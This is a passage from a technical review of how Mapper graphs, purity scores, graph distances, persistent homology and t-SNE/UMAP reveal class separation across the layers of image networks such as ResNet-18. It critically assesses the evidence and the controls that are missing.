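Doimo, Ansuini and colleagues (2020), in *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks*, found a different structure in the early layers by looking for density peaks, regions where images lie closer together than in the surrounding space. The initial layers of their ImageNet networks had a single peak. Later layers had several peaks that followed the hierarchy of the categories, and peaks for individual categories appeared very abruptly, only close to the output.

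*An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) describes this transition in ResNet-152, a residual network with 152 layers. Many of the peaks between layers 142 and 153 resemble ImageNet's hierarchy. The peaks for animals and artefacts then break up into small peaks, each containing images of a single class.

These results are compatible because the two methods detect different kinds of structure. A linear classifier can draw a boundary through a continuous cloud as long as most of the animals lie on one side, whereas a density peak needs a sparser region around it. DBSCAN also relies on differences in density, so one would expect a mapper graph to stay mixed in early layers even where a linear classifier could already separate broad groups. The late fork between horses and deer is consistent with this. Because of this reliance on density, a mixed graph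 is only weak evidence that an early layer lacks information about the classes.

### Six layers of ResNet-18

Purvine and colleagues ran the most complete Mapper test of how class separation changes with depth. They built graphs for six layers of ResNet-18, from layer 4 to layer 16, and changed only ε between layers.

With one random position per image, the classes separate gradually more clearly towards the later layers. The separation is clearest at layer 16, where single-class branches lead away from the mixed core. Graphs built from all positions show a similar pattern. Purvine and colleagues take this agreement as a sign that the result is robust to the choice of positions. This is a fairly weak test, though, because both sets of graphs come from the same images and trained network, and the random positions are a subset of all the positions.

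At layer 15, the graph already has notable forks between classes if each image contributes the position with the most foreground in its receptive field. These forks are less obvious with random positions or all positions. Classes also separate clearly at layers 15 and 16 with background positions, and taking five foreground or background positions per image gives similar results.

The foreground graph's larger ε can't by itself have created the extra forks, because a larger radius tends to merge classes. The foreground activations may have larger norms or wider gaps between the classes. But the random graph's smaller radius may also have caused DBSCAN to reject more points, including some that would have formed single-class branches.

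Purvine and colleagues conclude from the background graphs that background pixels are probably important for separating the classes. This is hard to establish in such late layers, because the activation at a "background" position can depend on the whole animal.

The last few layers are a better test of learning than the full range from layer 4 to layer 16, because by layer 13 the receptive field is already 61 pixels wide and covers nearly the whole image from every position. If the graphs become clearer between layers 13 and 16, a larger view of the image can explain little of the change, and the features have probably become more specific to each class. However, pixels near the centre of a field usually have more influence than those near its edge, so the area that most affects the features may still be growing.

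### Noise in the images

Purvine and colleagues also added normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images and rebuilt the graphs for layer 16. At σ = 0.1, the graphs were stable. As the noise increased, the classes became less distinct. At σ = 0.3, the branches were less clear in the graphs built from all positions and from the top foreground position, but the graph built from the top five foreground positions still had clear branches.

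Purvine and colleagues suggest that using five positions may make the graph more robust to noise. Another, less interesting explanation is that five positions from one photograph can form a single-class cluster by themselves, even after the classes as a whole have mixed.

The weaker branches fit the expectation that noise makes a classifier less accurate, but Purvine and colleagues don't report the network's accuracy on the noisy images. In *HOLE*, Athreya and Rosen (2025) made this comparison for a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. They used persistent homology to follow how groups of CIFAR-10 images merge as the distance threshold increases.

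The transformer's accuracy was 96.0% on clean images. Normally distributed noise reduced it to 91.5%, and the classes merged at smaller distances. Noise that corrupted 10% of the pixels with extreme values reduced accuracy to 62.0%, and most classes merged at even smaller distances. In this network, at least, the noise that reduced class separation more also reduced accuracy more.

Class separation in a mapper graph does not track accuracy exactly. When Athreya and Rosen stored the transformer's weights with less precision, its accuracy fell by only two percentage points, but several class clusters broke into pieces. A graph with weaker branches may therefore come from a network that still labels nearly all its images correctly.

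### Ten ImageNet classes in four networks

To check that their observations didn't depend on ResNet-18 or CIFAR-10, Purvine and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten ImageNet classes and four pretrained networks, including InceptionV3, a later and larger relative of InceptionV1. They cropped the images to 224 × 224 pixels and, for each network, built one graph from random positions and one from foreground positions.

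| Network | Parameters | ε for random positions | ε for foreground positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 11.6 million | 51.5 | 55.0 |
| InceptionV1 | 6.6 million | 25.0 | 38.5 |
| InceptionV3 | 27.2 million | 45.0 | 56.0 |
| AlexNet | 61.1 million | 37.0 | 35.0 |

Purvine and colleagues report that the structures they had seen with CIFAR-10 also appear in these networks. Branches are therefore unlikely to be peculiar to ResNet-18 or to very small images. However, all eight graphs come from the last layer, so the experiment doesn't test whether separation increases with depth. Rathore and colleagues had also already found branches in two of the four networks, although they had trained ResNet-18 on different images.

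The result may also depend on the ten classes chosen, since ten dog breeds would be much harder to separate than ten unrelated objects.

### Judgements by eye and missing controls

Purvine and colleagues used purity scores, which also rise with depth, but otherwise compared the mapper graphs by eye. Their reading of the foreground and background graphs did not convince Ballester and colleagues.

Yan and colleagues tested their graph-comparison software with five deep-learning researchers who were familiar with activations but not with mapper graphs. One of them at first misread the positions of the nodes as a sign of how close the clusters were.

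Comparing the graph with the network's errors would make such judgements less subjective. Yan and colleagues did this for their BERT model. After two passes through the training data, one region of the graph mixed two roles of the word "like", and the model labelled 64.5% of the words in that region correctly. After six passes, the two roles had separated and the accuracy was 100%.

The same check would work for test images of horses and deer. The fork would be informative about how the network classifies them if most confusions between the two classes occurred in their shared node, and much less informative if confusions were just as common far out on the branches.

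A further weakness is that the evidence from ResNet-18 comes from a small group of people. Archit Rathore and Bei Wang co-wrote all three Mapper studies of this network. *Mapper Interactive* and the study by Purvine and colleagues both give an ε of 8.71 for the last layer, so they may have used the same activations. *Mapper Interactive* also uses the same layer, number of intervals and overlap as the horse and deer graph of Rathore and colleagues. The fork between horses and deer is therefore better treated as one finding reported in several papers than as several independent findings.

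Purvine and colleagues used only one trained network for these graphs, but they point out that the distances they calculated between layers with persistent homology barely changed across 100 training runs. This suggests that the general shape of the activations is stable, but it is little evidence that particular branches are, because the distances could stay the same even if horses shared a branch with deer in one run and with dogs in another.

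The lack of an untrained network as a control matters more in light of *How deep is deep enough?* (2018), which used a numerical score to measure how well classes separate in each layer of several networks. One was a deep belief network, which learns the patterns in its input without labels, but the separation between handwritten digits in this network increased over about 30 layers.

Some of the increase with depth can therefore come from structure in the images that a network would learn even without labels, so better separation in later layers doesn't prove that a network learned it from the labels. This experiment can't replace a test of an untrained ResNet-18, because digits are much simpler than photographs and the deep belief network had still learned from its images.

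### Recent work on other networks

No Mapper study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the comparison across layers on a convolutional network or a vision transformer. Yan and colleagues built Mapper graphs of 5,000 photographs, but only from the final output of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. They used the distance between each photograph and its caption as the lens, and the graph was a chain with finer structure where the two matched well. *Latent Space Topology Evolution in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2025) uses a construction similar to Mapper to follow data from layer to layer, but in simple networks without convolutions.

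Other recent projects study layers of image networks without Mapper. *ChannelExplorer* (Rahat-uz-Zaman, Wang and Rosen, 2025) presents software that builds a hierarchy of classes from the confusion between them in each layer. *Transformer Geometry Observatory TGO-IV* (2026) applies persistent homology to successive layers of a vision transformer.

The closest recent test of class separation across layers is the work of Athreya and Rosen. They used 200 test images from CIFAR-10, 20 per class, and the 12 layers of their vision transformer, the last of which is layer 11. They linked images whose activations point in similar directions and examined the groups that formed as they relaxed the threshold. Their main score, homogeneity, shows how well each class stays together:

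$$H = \frac1N \sum_j \max_k |T_j \cap C_k|,$$

where N is the number of images, $T_j$ is the set of images in class j and $C_k$ is the set of images in group k. If every image is in a group of its own, H is 10/200 = 0.05.

Homogeneity stayed near 0.05 through the early and middle layers, then rose to 0.77 in layer 10 and 0.87 in layer 11. The number of groups fell from about 199 to 33. A second score, P, is the share of images that belong to the most common class in their group. It was above 0.95 in every layer, but this means little in the early layers, because a group of one image always contains a single class.

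Athreya and Rosen used the class labels to choose the threshold for each layer, by maximising 0.7P + 0.3H. Putting every image in its own group gives 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.715, while putting all the images in one group gives 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.37. In the early layers, no threshold produced groups that were clearly better than leaving almost every image on its own. This is fairly strong evidence against separate class clusters in those layers, since they chose the most favourable threshold for each layer. But 20 images per class is a small sample, and a larger one might reveal groups in earlier layers.

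The transformer result fills two gaps in the Mapper evidence. It uses test images, so the network can't have separated them by memorising their labels. It also compares directions instead of slicing by norm, so the late separation can't come from the norm lens. However, it doesn't show that the same forks would appear in a Mapper graph. A transformer pretrained on a large ImageNet collection may also organise its layers differently from a ResNet-18 trained only on CIFAR-10. The rise within the last few layers is more abrupt than the gradual change Purvine and colleagues describe, and closer to the sharp transition Doimo and colleagues found in convolutional networks.

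## Measuring separation and comparing layers with numbers

People looking at the same mapper graphs have disagreed about whether the classes separate. A numerical score can settle some of these disagreements, but only if it reflects class separation rather than something else, such as the clustering radius or the size of the nodes.

### Purity

*Experimental Observations of the Topology of Convolutional Neural Network Activations* defines three purity scores. The node-wise purity of node i is

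$$\alpha_i = \frac{1}{c_i},$$

where $c_i$ is the number of different class labels in the node. A node with one class scores 1, and a node with all ten CIFAR-10 classes scores 0.1. The point-wise purity of a point x is the average over the $n_x$ nodes that contain it, and the class-wise purity of class k is the average over the class's $N_k$ points:

$$\beta_x = \frac{1}{n_x}\sum_{i \ni x}\alpha_i, \qquad \gamma_k = \frac{1}{N_k}\sum_{x \in k}\beta_x.$$

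In the twelve-point example with ε = 1.5, the core contains both classes and scores 0.5, while the other four nodes score 1. The mean node-wise purity is 4.5/5 = 0.90. H1 lies only in the core, so its point-wise purity is 0.5. H2 lies in the core and in a horse node, which gives 0.75, and the other four horses score 1. The class-wise purity of the horses is therefore 5.25/6 ≈ 0.88, and the deer have the same score.

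With ε = 3.5, the same twelve points give two mixed nodes and two single-class nodes. Mean node-wise purity falls to 0.75 and class-wise purity to 0.71. At ε = 4 and above, every node is mixed and all scores are 0.5. Since ε also differs between the layers of ResNet-18, some of the difference in purity between two layers could come from ε.

Purvine and colleagues found that node-wise purity was higher in deeper layers of ResNet-18, and class-wise purity generally rose too. The choice of positions made little difference, though taking the top five foreground positions gave slightly higher node-wise purity than the other rules, and random positions gave lower purity. One would expect a small advantage for the top five even without better separation, because five points from one photograph always share a label.

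Class-wise purity stayed below 0.6 for all ten classes, in every layer and with every sampling rule that they plotted. With ten classes, no point in the graph can score less than 0.1. If a share s of a class's points lies only in single-class nodes, then

$$s + 0.1\,(1-s) \le \gamma_k < 0.6,$$

so s is below 0.56. At least 44% of the points in every class must therefore lie in at least one mixed node, even in the last layer. This is a useful correction to the drawings, where the long single-class branches attract more attention than the few large nodes in the middle.

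The calculation assumes that the average excludes points that DBSCAN rejected as noise. The definition doesn't cover these points, because their $n_x$ is zero and the formula would divide by zero. Excluding them means that a graph's purity can rise when DBSCAN rejects ambiguous points.

### What purity misses

Node-wise purity counts the classes in a node but ignores how many points each class has. A node with 99 deer and one horse scores 0.5, the same as a node with 50 of each. Adding one bird to the first node lowers its score to 0.33, although nearly all its points are still deer.

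One alternative is the majority share, the fraction of a node's points that belong to its most common class. Another is entropy. If $p_{ik}$ is the fraction of node i that belongs to class k, the two are

$$m_i = \max_k p_{ik}, \qquad h_i = -\sum_k p_{ik}\log_2 p_{ik}.$$

Entropy is 0 for a single-class node and 1 bit for an even split between two classes. For a node of 100 points, the three scores compare as follows:

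| Points in the node | Node-wise purity | Majority share | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 deer | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 99 deer, 1 horse | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.08 |
| 98 deer, 1 horse, 1 bird | 0.33 | 0.98 | 0.16 |
| 50 deer, 50 horses | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 10 from each of ten classes | 0.10 | 0.10 | 3.32 |

Majority share doesn't depend on which classes make up the rest of the node, whereas entropy is lower if the rest all belongs to one class than if it is spread over several. This difference matters little for a fork between two classes, and majority share is easier to read.

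Node size also affects purity. If labels were assigned at random from ten equally common classes, a node with five points would contain about four different classes and have an expected purity of 0.25. A node with 100 points would almost certainly contain all ten and score 0.1. A layer whose graph has smaller nodes can therefore score two and a half times as high without any class separation. Majority share and entropy have the same bias in small nodes. Shuffling the labels and recomputing the score gives the right baseline for each layer. The rise with depth would be much more convincing if it remained after subtracting that baseline.

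A mean over nodes also gives a node of five points as much influence as one of five thousand. Weighting nodes by size avoids this, but the result still depends on ε. In the twelve-point example, the size-weighted majority share is 0.88 at ε = 1.5 and 0.69 at ε = 3.5.

No version of purity uses the graph's edges. With KeplerMapper's default range, the twelve-point example at ε = 1.5 gives five disconnected nodes, one with mixed classes and four with a single class. Its mean node-wise purity is 0.90, the same as for the connected graph with two branches. Purity can therefore show that the nodes are mostly single-class, but supporting a claim about branches requires a separate count of forks or paths.

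### Distances between mapper graphs

One can also measure how much two layers' graphs differ, rather than scoring each graph separately. *Mapper Comparison with Wasserstein Metrics* (McCabe, 2018) developed such a distance to decide when new data have drifted so far from the old that a mapper graph needs rebuilding. It combines the structure of each graph with distances in the space of the original data, but two layers of a network usually don't share such a space because they have different numbers of channels.

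Zhou and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing which images the nodes contain. They treat a mapper graph as a hypergraph, a graph in which one edge can join any number of vertices. Each activation is a vertex, and each mapper node is a hyperedge that joins all the activations in its cluster. With one activation per image, layer 4 and layer 16 have the same 50,000 vertices, so only the hyperedges need matching.

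They match them by optimal transport, which finds the cheapest way to move a set of weights from one arrangement to another. Every node C in the first graph has a weight, and so does every node D in the second, with a total of 1 in each graph. A coupling ξ(C, D) specifies how much weight moves from C to D. In the simplest case, where all N points count equally and the only relation between points and nodes is membership, the distance is

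$$d(G,G')^2 = \min_{\xi}\sum_{C,D}\xi(C,D)\,\frac{|C \,\triangle\, D|}{N},$$

where $C \triangle D$ is the set of points that belong to exactly one of the two nodes. Moving weight between nodes with the same images costs nothing, and moving it between nodes with few images in common is expensive.

The two versions of the twelve-point graph show how this works. Weight each node by its number of points, so that both graphs have 16 units. Going from ε = 1.5 to ε = 3.5, the core and the two far nodes have exact counterparts and move at no cost. The near-horse and near-deer nodes, with 3 units each, both move to the outer core, {H2, H3, H4, D2, D3, D4}. Each differs from it by three of the twelve points. The result is

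$$d^2 = \frac{6}{16}\cdot\frac{3}{12} = \frac{3}{32}, \qquad d \approx 0.31.$$

The activations are identical, so this distance comes entirely from the clustering radius.

For the real graphs, Zhou and colleagues give more weight to points that belong to several nodes, and to nodes that contain many such points. They also tried two alternatives to simple membership, both of which measure a point's distance from a given node along a path of overlapping nodes. A step between two nodes on this path is shorter if they have a higher Jaccard index in one version, or if they share more points in the other.

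ResNet-18 provides 16 convolutional layers, and the published comparison covers layers 4, 8 and 12 to 15, each against layer 16. Zhou and colleagues used the same cover, minPts and rule for choosing ε as Purvine and colleagues. The optimisation can stop at a solution that isn't the best, so they ran it from ten random starting points for each pair of layers.

Zhou and colleagues expected the distance to fall as the layers approached the last one. With simple membership, it generally did, for both random and foreground positions. With the other two versions, it rose sharply at layer 14. They leave the rise for further study and recommend simple membership, arguing that whether two nodes overlap matters more than how much they overlap. That argument is reasonable, but simple membership is also the version whose results matched their hypothesis, so those results only modestly support the idea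 that the graphs converge steadily.

Even a steady fall would not show that the classes separate, because the distance doesn't use class labels. Layer 15 could be close to layer 16 because both group the images by background colour. The number of nodes also affects the distance. In a second experiment, Zhou and colleagues summarised 3D models of an armadillo and a rabbit at four levels of detail. The armadillo's graph shrank from 506 nodes to 23, and its distance from the most detailed graph increased at each step. If an early layer's graph has far fewer nodes than the last layer's, this difference in coarseness could account for part of the distance between them.

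The coupling is perhaps more informative than the distance, because it shows which nodes correspond. Zhou and colleagues coloured the single-class nodes of layer 15 by class and transferred each colour to the best-matching node in layer 16. Many nodes in layer 16 received the colour of their true class, and two branches in layer 15 mapped onto the matching branches in layer 16.

This result is partly due to the purity of the nodes. If a layer-15 node contains only trucks, every layer-16 node that shares images with it also contains trucks, and most of those nodes may well be on the truck branch. Tracing a mixed node of horses and deer through later layers would be more interesting, because it would show whether the images end up on two branches.

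### Following groups from layer to layer

TopoAlign, the software of Yan and colleagues, makes this kind of tracing easier. It joins the two graphs into one by adding an edge between any two nodes that share data items. It then computes both layouts together, adding to the usual forces a term that pulls corresponding nodes towards each other:

$$L = L_1 + L_2 + \lambda\sum_{(i,j)} w_{ij}\,\lVert p_i - p_j\rVert^2.$$

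Here $L_1$ and $L_2$ are the ordinary layout energies of the two graphs, $p_i$ is the position of node i on the page, and $w_{ij}$ is the Jaccard index of the items in nodes i and j. The two layouts are independent when λ = 0, and increasing λ places groups that contain the same items in similar positions in both drawings.

To find matching regions, TopoAlign divides the joint graph by spectral clustering, which groups nodes so that many edges lie inside each group and few lead out of it. Each group normally contains a piece of both graphs. The software then labels the match by its pattern. In a one-to-one match, one connected piece corresponds to one piece in the other graph. In a fan-out, one piece corresponds to several, and in a fan-in, several correspond to one. The remaining labels are for pieces that cross over and pieces with no counterpart.

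Yan and colleagues compared graphs of BERT after two and after six passes through its training data, and the default settings gave 78 matching regions. These settings divided one connected piece of the earlier graph among seven regions. When Yan and colleagues gave more weight to the earlier graph's own edges, the seven regions became one. The number of groups that appear to split therefore depends partly on these weights, and Yan and colleagues present the regions as places to start looking rather than as a definitive matching.

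In a similar comparison of BERT with a much smaller version, the larger model labelled every word in one region correctly, while the smaller one labelled only 58% correctly. The smaller model also mixed three roles of the word "like" that the larger one kept apart. For CLIP, the software compared photographs with their captions. The image graph grouped women together whether or not a fire hydrant was present, while the caption graph grouped hydrants together with or without a woman.

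The same display could show what happens to horses and deer between layers 15 and 16. However, the pattern labels count connected pieces, and the two branches in layer 16 still meet at a shared node. If the region includes that node, the software would label the match one-to-one even though the graph has forked, so a user would need to look at the nodes to see the fork. TopoAlign also handles only two graphs at a time, so following 16 layers would take 15 comparisons.

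*Latent Space Topology Evolution in Multilayer Perceptrons* links all the layers in a single structure. A multilayer perceptron is a simple network in which every value in one layer can influence every value in the next. The method starts with groups of similar outputs and works backwards. For each group in a layer, it finds the points in the previous layer that lead to it and divides them into connected pieces. These pieces become the previous layer's groups, so every group leads to exactly one group in the next layer. A point's trajectory is the sequence of groups it passes through.

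The paper tests this on two small problems. In the first, a network with three hidden values separates two concentric circles, and 297 of the 300 points follow one of two trajectories. The second uses 2,126 recordings of fetal heart rate, which the paper divides into normal and concerning patterns. In a network with four hidden layers, all the changes in connected pieces and loops occurred within the first three layers. A replacement network with one hidden layer reached 96% accuracy.

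This construction would not be suitable for finding the layer where two classes separate. Two points that share a group in one layer must share a group in every later layer, so trajectories can merge but never split. If the network's outputs for two classes fall in separate groups, the construction works backwards and keeps those points apart in every earlier layer, however close together they lie. The diagram therefore could not show a horse and a deer that share a node in layer 15 and separate in layer 16. The method is better at showing how several scattered groups of one class come together.

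Neither project used the layers of a convolutional network. Of these methods, only Zhou and colleagues' distance has published results for those layers.

### Persistent homology across 100 networks

Purvine and colleagues also compared layers without building mapper graphs. From each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, they took the activation with the largest L2 norm, then computed the persistent homology of the resulting point cloud. A persistence diagram shows each component or loop as one point. They compared the diagrams using the sliced Wasserstein distance, which projects two diagrams onto lines at many angles and combines the Wasserstein distances between the projections.

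The distances between the layers of ResNet-18 formed a grid-like pattern. Earlier work found a similar pattern with another measure and attributed it to the shortcuts in residual networks.

To test whether the distances depend on the random starting weights, Purvine and colleagues trained 100 networks with different seeds. They measured the distance from layer 9 of one network, A, to each of A's other layers, and from A's layer 9 to each layer of another network, B. The correlation between the two sets of distances, averaged over the 99 choices of B, was about 0.907. Averaged over every choice of layer in A, it was about 0.910.

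In a second test, Purvine and colleagues examined the measure's sensitivity. They removed principal components, the main directions of variation, from a layer's cloud and measured the distance between the reduced cloud and the original. Their threshold was the average distance between that layer and the same layer in the other 99 networks. With a good measure, the distance should exceed this threshold once the removal has changed the layer substantially. Whether the distance exceeded it depended heavily on the layer's depth, and they report that the measure fails the test, as does centred kernel alignment, a widely used similarity score.

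They nevertheless conclude that the topological structure of the clouds behind their mapper graphs is independent of the training run. The correlation of 0.91 is weaker evidence for this than it seems. Correlation ignores scale, so distances of 1, 2 and 3 correlate perfectly with distances of 10, 20 and 30. The heat maps of two of the networks look nearly identical, so the scales probably agree too. But the layers of ResNet-18 also differ in their number of channels, in the same way in every network, so some of the agreement would occur whatever the networks had learned.

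The failed sensitivity test strengthens this concern, because a distance that can miss the removal of important directions from a layer could also miss important differences between two training runs.

Persistence diagrams don't record which images form a component, so they can't show whether the same classes share a branch in every run. They also come from different images and positions than the mapper graphs and don't depend on a cover or a clustering radius.

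A more direct test would be to compare the mapper graphs of the retrained networks. The distance of Zhou and colleagues would suit this, provided that every graph uses the same images and positions.

### Measures that need no graph

A graph is not necessary for measuring how far two classes overlap. Waagen, Rainey and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing Inter-Layer Functional Mappings of Deep Learning Models*, used a statistic based on the minimal spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the points. They pooled the points of two classes, built the tree and counted the links S that join points of different classes. For classes with n and m points, the Henze–Penrose statistic is

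$$\mathcal H = 1 - S\,\frac{n+m}{2nm}.$$

The statistic is close to 0 if the two classes are well mixed and close to 1 if they are well separated. In the twelve-point example, the tree runs along both rays and crosses between them once, from H1 to D1. With S = 1 and six points in each class, the statistic is 1 − 12/72 ≈ 0.83, the highest value possible for so few points.

Cutting every link of the tree that is longer than ε leaves the same clusters that DBSCAN finds with minPts = 2, apart from isolated points. The statistic doesn't need an ε because it counts links between classes at all lengths. A single bridge between two classes counts as only one link among many, whereas in DBSCAN it can merge the two classes into one cluster.

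Another option is a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on the activations of one layer while the network stays fixed. Its accuracy on new images shows how well flat boundaries separate the classes at that layer. For the twelve points, a straight line between the rays gives 100% accuracy.

| Measure on the same twelve points | ε = 1.5 | ε = 3.5 | ε = 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean node-wise purity | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
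| Class-wise purity | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Henze–Penrose statistic | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Accuracy of the best straight line | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Waagen and colleagues applied the statistic to a small network with four convolutional layers followed by two fully connected ones. They used 1,000 images per class and computed the statistic for all 45 pairs of classes. Because they treated an image's whole output at a layer as one point, small receptive fields can't explain any mixing in the early layers.

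In the raw pixels of CIFAR-10, the statistic ranged from 0.05 to 0.8. Cats and dogs were among the least separated pairs, along with birds and deer, while ships and frogs were the most separated. Some classes are therefore already separated before the network processes the images.

Waagen and colleagues included two controls that the Mapper studies lack. The first was the untrained network, in which depth alone did not separate the classes further. Its random layers mostly preserved the separation in the pixels, with no significant change from one layer to the next, until the final layer reduced 512 values to ten and lost some of that separation.

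The second control was a set of networks trained on CIFAR-10 with shuffled labels. The table shows how much the mean separation on training images increased during training, as a range over five networks.

| Layer | True labels | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | −0.01 to 0.01 | −0.01 to 0.00 |
| Convolution 2 | −0.02 to 0.04 | −0.01 to 0.01 |
| Convolution 3 | 0.10 to 0.17 | −0.02 to 0.01 |
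| Convolution 4 | 0.13 to 0.21 | −0.01 to 0.01 |
| Fully connected 1 | 0.23 to 0.26 | 0.02 to 0.05 |
| Fully connected 2 | 0.61 to 0.72 | 0.99 to 1.00 |

With true labels, the classes began to separate in the third convolutional layer. With shuffled labels, separation hardly changed across the convolutional layers, and the fully connected layers then separated the completely mixed "classes" almost perfectly. On validation images, no layer consistently improved the separation of the shuffled classes, so the final separation on the training images was pure memorisation.

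Even with true labels, the last layer raised the mean separation of training images by 0.15 to 0.29, compared with 0.06 to 0.12 for validation images. Most Mapper graphs of CIFAR-10 use training images, so the branches they show for late layers may similarly exaggerate the separation.

It is less clear whether memorisation would occur in the same part of ResNet-18. That network has only one fully connected layer, which is linear, so if it memorised shuffled labels, its convolutional layers would have to do most of the memorising. The gain in the third and fourth convolutional layers is more relevant, because it occurred only with true labels. Waagen and colleagues repeated the analysis with distances based on angles and got consistent results, so vector lengths are unlikely to explain the gain.

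Other measures show separation starting at different depths. Alsallakh and colleagues used linear classifiers and found broad groups of classes in early layers, while Athreya and Rosen's more recent transformer study found compact class groups only in the last two layers. The spanning tree uses a different criterion from both. It requires neighbours to mostly share a label, but it doesn't require a gap between the classes.

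Neural collapse describes what can happen at the far end of this process. If training continues long after a network labels all its training images correctly, the last-layer vectors of each class tend to shrink towards their class average. The averages also tend to spread out evenly. Measured from their common centre, the averages of K classes approach equal lengths and equal angles, with

$$\cos\theta = -\frac{1}{K-1}.$$

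For ten classes, this gives an angle of about 96° between every pair. Complete collapse would leave deer no closer to horses than to ships, which seems to conflict with the branch that deer and horses share in the last layer of ResNet-18. But the mapper graph uses activations at single positions, before the network averages over them, while neural collapse concerns the averaged vectors. Training may also have stopped well short of collapse. Computing the angles between the same network's class averages would show which explanation is right.

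A linear probe or the Henze–Penrose statistic is better than a mapper graph for finding the layer at which two classes separate. Both give a number for each layer that doesn't depend on a cover or an ε, and are easy to repeat with new images, new seeds and shuffled labels. The 45 pairwise values also show which classes are close.

A Mapper graph is useful once there is a particular pair of classes to investigate. A low separation score for horses and deer could mean that the two classes overlap everywhere or only among weak activations, and the graph can show which. It also lists the images in the node where the classes meet. Distinct forms of a class, such as minibuses seen from the side and from the front, may occupy separate branches of the graph, whereas a class-pair score combines them into one value.

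## Mapper compared with t-SNE and UMAP

A researcher who wants to see whether horses and deer separate in some layer can plot each activation as a point on a plane, colour the points by class and look for groups. This approach is more familiar than Mapper, and t-SNE and UMAP are the best-known methods for it. Like Mapper, they start from distances in the full space of several hundred dimensions and don't use the class labels to arrange the points. But they keep different information from that space than Mapper does, which affects whether a fork between two classes would be visible.

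### How t-SNE arranges points

As van der Maaten and Hinton (2008) explain in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, the method starts by turning distances into probabilities. Suppose someone draws a neighbour for the point $x_i$ at random, favouring points close to it. The probability of drawing $x_j$ is

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp\big(-\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2\big)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp\big(-\lVert x_i-x_k\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2\big)}.$$

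The width $\sigma_i$ controls how quickly the probability falls with distance. Users choose a perplexity, and the program finds the width that gives each point this perplexity. Perplexity is a soft count of neighbours, equal to $2^{H_i}$, where $H_i$ is the entropy of the point's probabilities in bits. At a perplexity of 50, a point's probabilities are spread about as widely as if it had 50 equally likely neighbours. Typical values lie between 5 and 50.

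The widths are small in dense regions and large in sparse ones. A tight group and a loose group of the same size can therefore have nearly the same probabilities, so the area a group covers on the map is a poor guide to how spread out it is in the original space.

The program then averages the two directions, $p_{ij} = (p_{j|i}+p_{i|j})/2N$, and looks for positions $y_i$ on the plane that give similar values. On the plane it uses a different formula, based on Student's t-distribution with one degree of freedom:

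$$q_{ij} = \frac{(1+\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k\neq l}(1+\lVert y_k-y_l\rVert^2)^{-1}}.$$

t-SNE uses a t-distribution on the plane because a plane has too little room. In ten dimensions, eleven points can all be equally far from each other, but on a plane only three can. An earlier version of the method used a bell curve on the plane as well as in the original space, and the many moderately distant points crushed the map together in the middle. The t-distribution has a heavier tail, which lets these points move further out. Before normalisation, the distance for a similarity of 0.5 rises only slightly, from 0.8 under the old formula to 1.0 under the new one, while the distance for a similarity of 0.01 rises from 2.1 to 9.9. This opens gaps between groups, so the width of those gaps on the page depends partly on the formula.

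To fit the positions, the program moves the dots in small steps to reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\Vert\,Q) = \sum_{i\neq j} p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}.$$

This loss penalises placing two close neighbours far apart on the map much more heavily than placing two distant points close together. A t-SNE map therefore preserves small neighbourhoods fairly well but loses much of the large-scale arrangement. The loss also has many local optima, so a different starting position can give a different map.

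### How UMAP builds and draws its graph

McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018), in *UMAP*, derive their method from topology, but the computation itself is a matter of weighted graphs. The program finds the k nearest neighbours of each point and gives the edge from $x_i$ to its neighbour $x_j$ the weight

$$w_{j|i} = \exp\left(-\frac{\max(0,\; d(x_i,x_j)-\rho_i)}{\sigma_i}\right),$$

where $\rho_i$ is the distance from $x_i$ to its nearest neighbour. That neighbour always gets a weight of 1. The program chooses $\sigma_i$ so that the weights from each point add up to $\log_2 k$, which is 4.3 for 20 neighbours. If two points give the edge between them different weights, a and b, the combined weight is $a+b-ab$.

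On the plane, the similarity of two dots at distance d is $v = 1/(1+\alpha d^{2\beta})$. The program then reduces the cross-entropy between the weights w in the original space and the similarities v on the page:

$$\sum_{\text{pairs}} \left[\, w\log\frac{w}{v} + (1-w)\log\frac{1-w}{1-v}\,\right].$$

The first term pulls neighbours together and the second pushes other points apart. To save time, the program applies the push only to a random sample of points.

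The number of neighbours, k, sets the scale of the structure that UMAP can detect. A small k captures fine detail but tends to break the cloud into pieces, while a large k captures the broad shape but averages out the detail. The minimum distance affects only the drawing, because it fixes $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which control how tightly the dots can pack. McInnes and colleagues regard it as essentially aesthetic.

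UMAP and Mapper work in similar ways, though their pictures look different. *Topological Data Analysis in smart manufacturing* (2023) describes both as topologically driven methods. Both build a graph in the original space, then draw it using a force-directed layout. But UMAP's graph has a node for every activation, and the usual picture leaves out the edges. With 20 neighbours each, 300,000 activations would produce up to six million edges.

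UMAP's graph can contain loops. If points lie evenly around a circle, for example, linking each to its neighbours gives a ring. Rathore and colleagues' claim that the graph preserves only the connections within small patches, and does not capture loops or branches, therefore seems too strong. However, the ring is hard to find among millions of edges. Mapper's advantage here is that it compresses the point cloud into a few hundred nodes, so a person can see the ring.

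### What can be read from each picture

| Question | Mapper | t-SNE | UMAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the program compute in the original space? | Lens values, and clusters within each slice | Neighbour probabilities | A weighted neighbour graph |
| What does one mark stand for? | A cluster, from a handful of activations to thousands | One activation | One activation |
| How does a connection between two groups appear? | As an edge, if they share activations | As dots lying close together | As dots lying close together |
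| Does the width of a gap mean anything? | No | Very little | Very little |
| Does the size of a group mean anything? | Node size can show the number of activations | Area says little about spread | Area says little about spread |
| What is missing from the page? | Positions inside clusters, and noise points | Most large distances | Most large distances, and the graph's edges |
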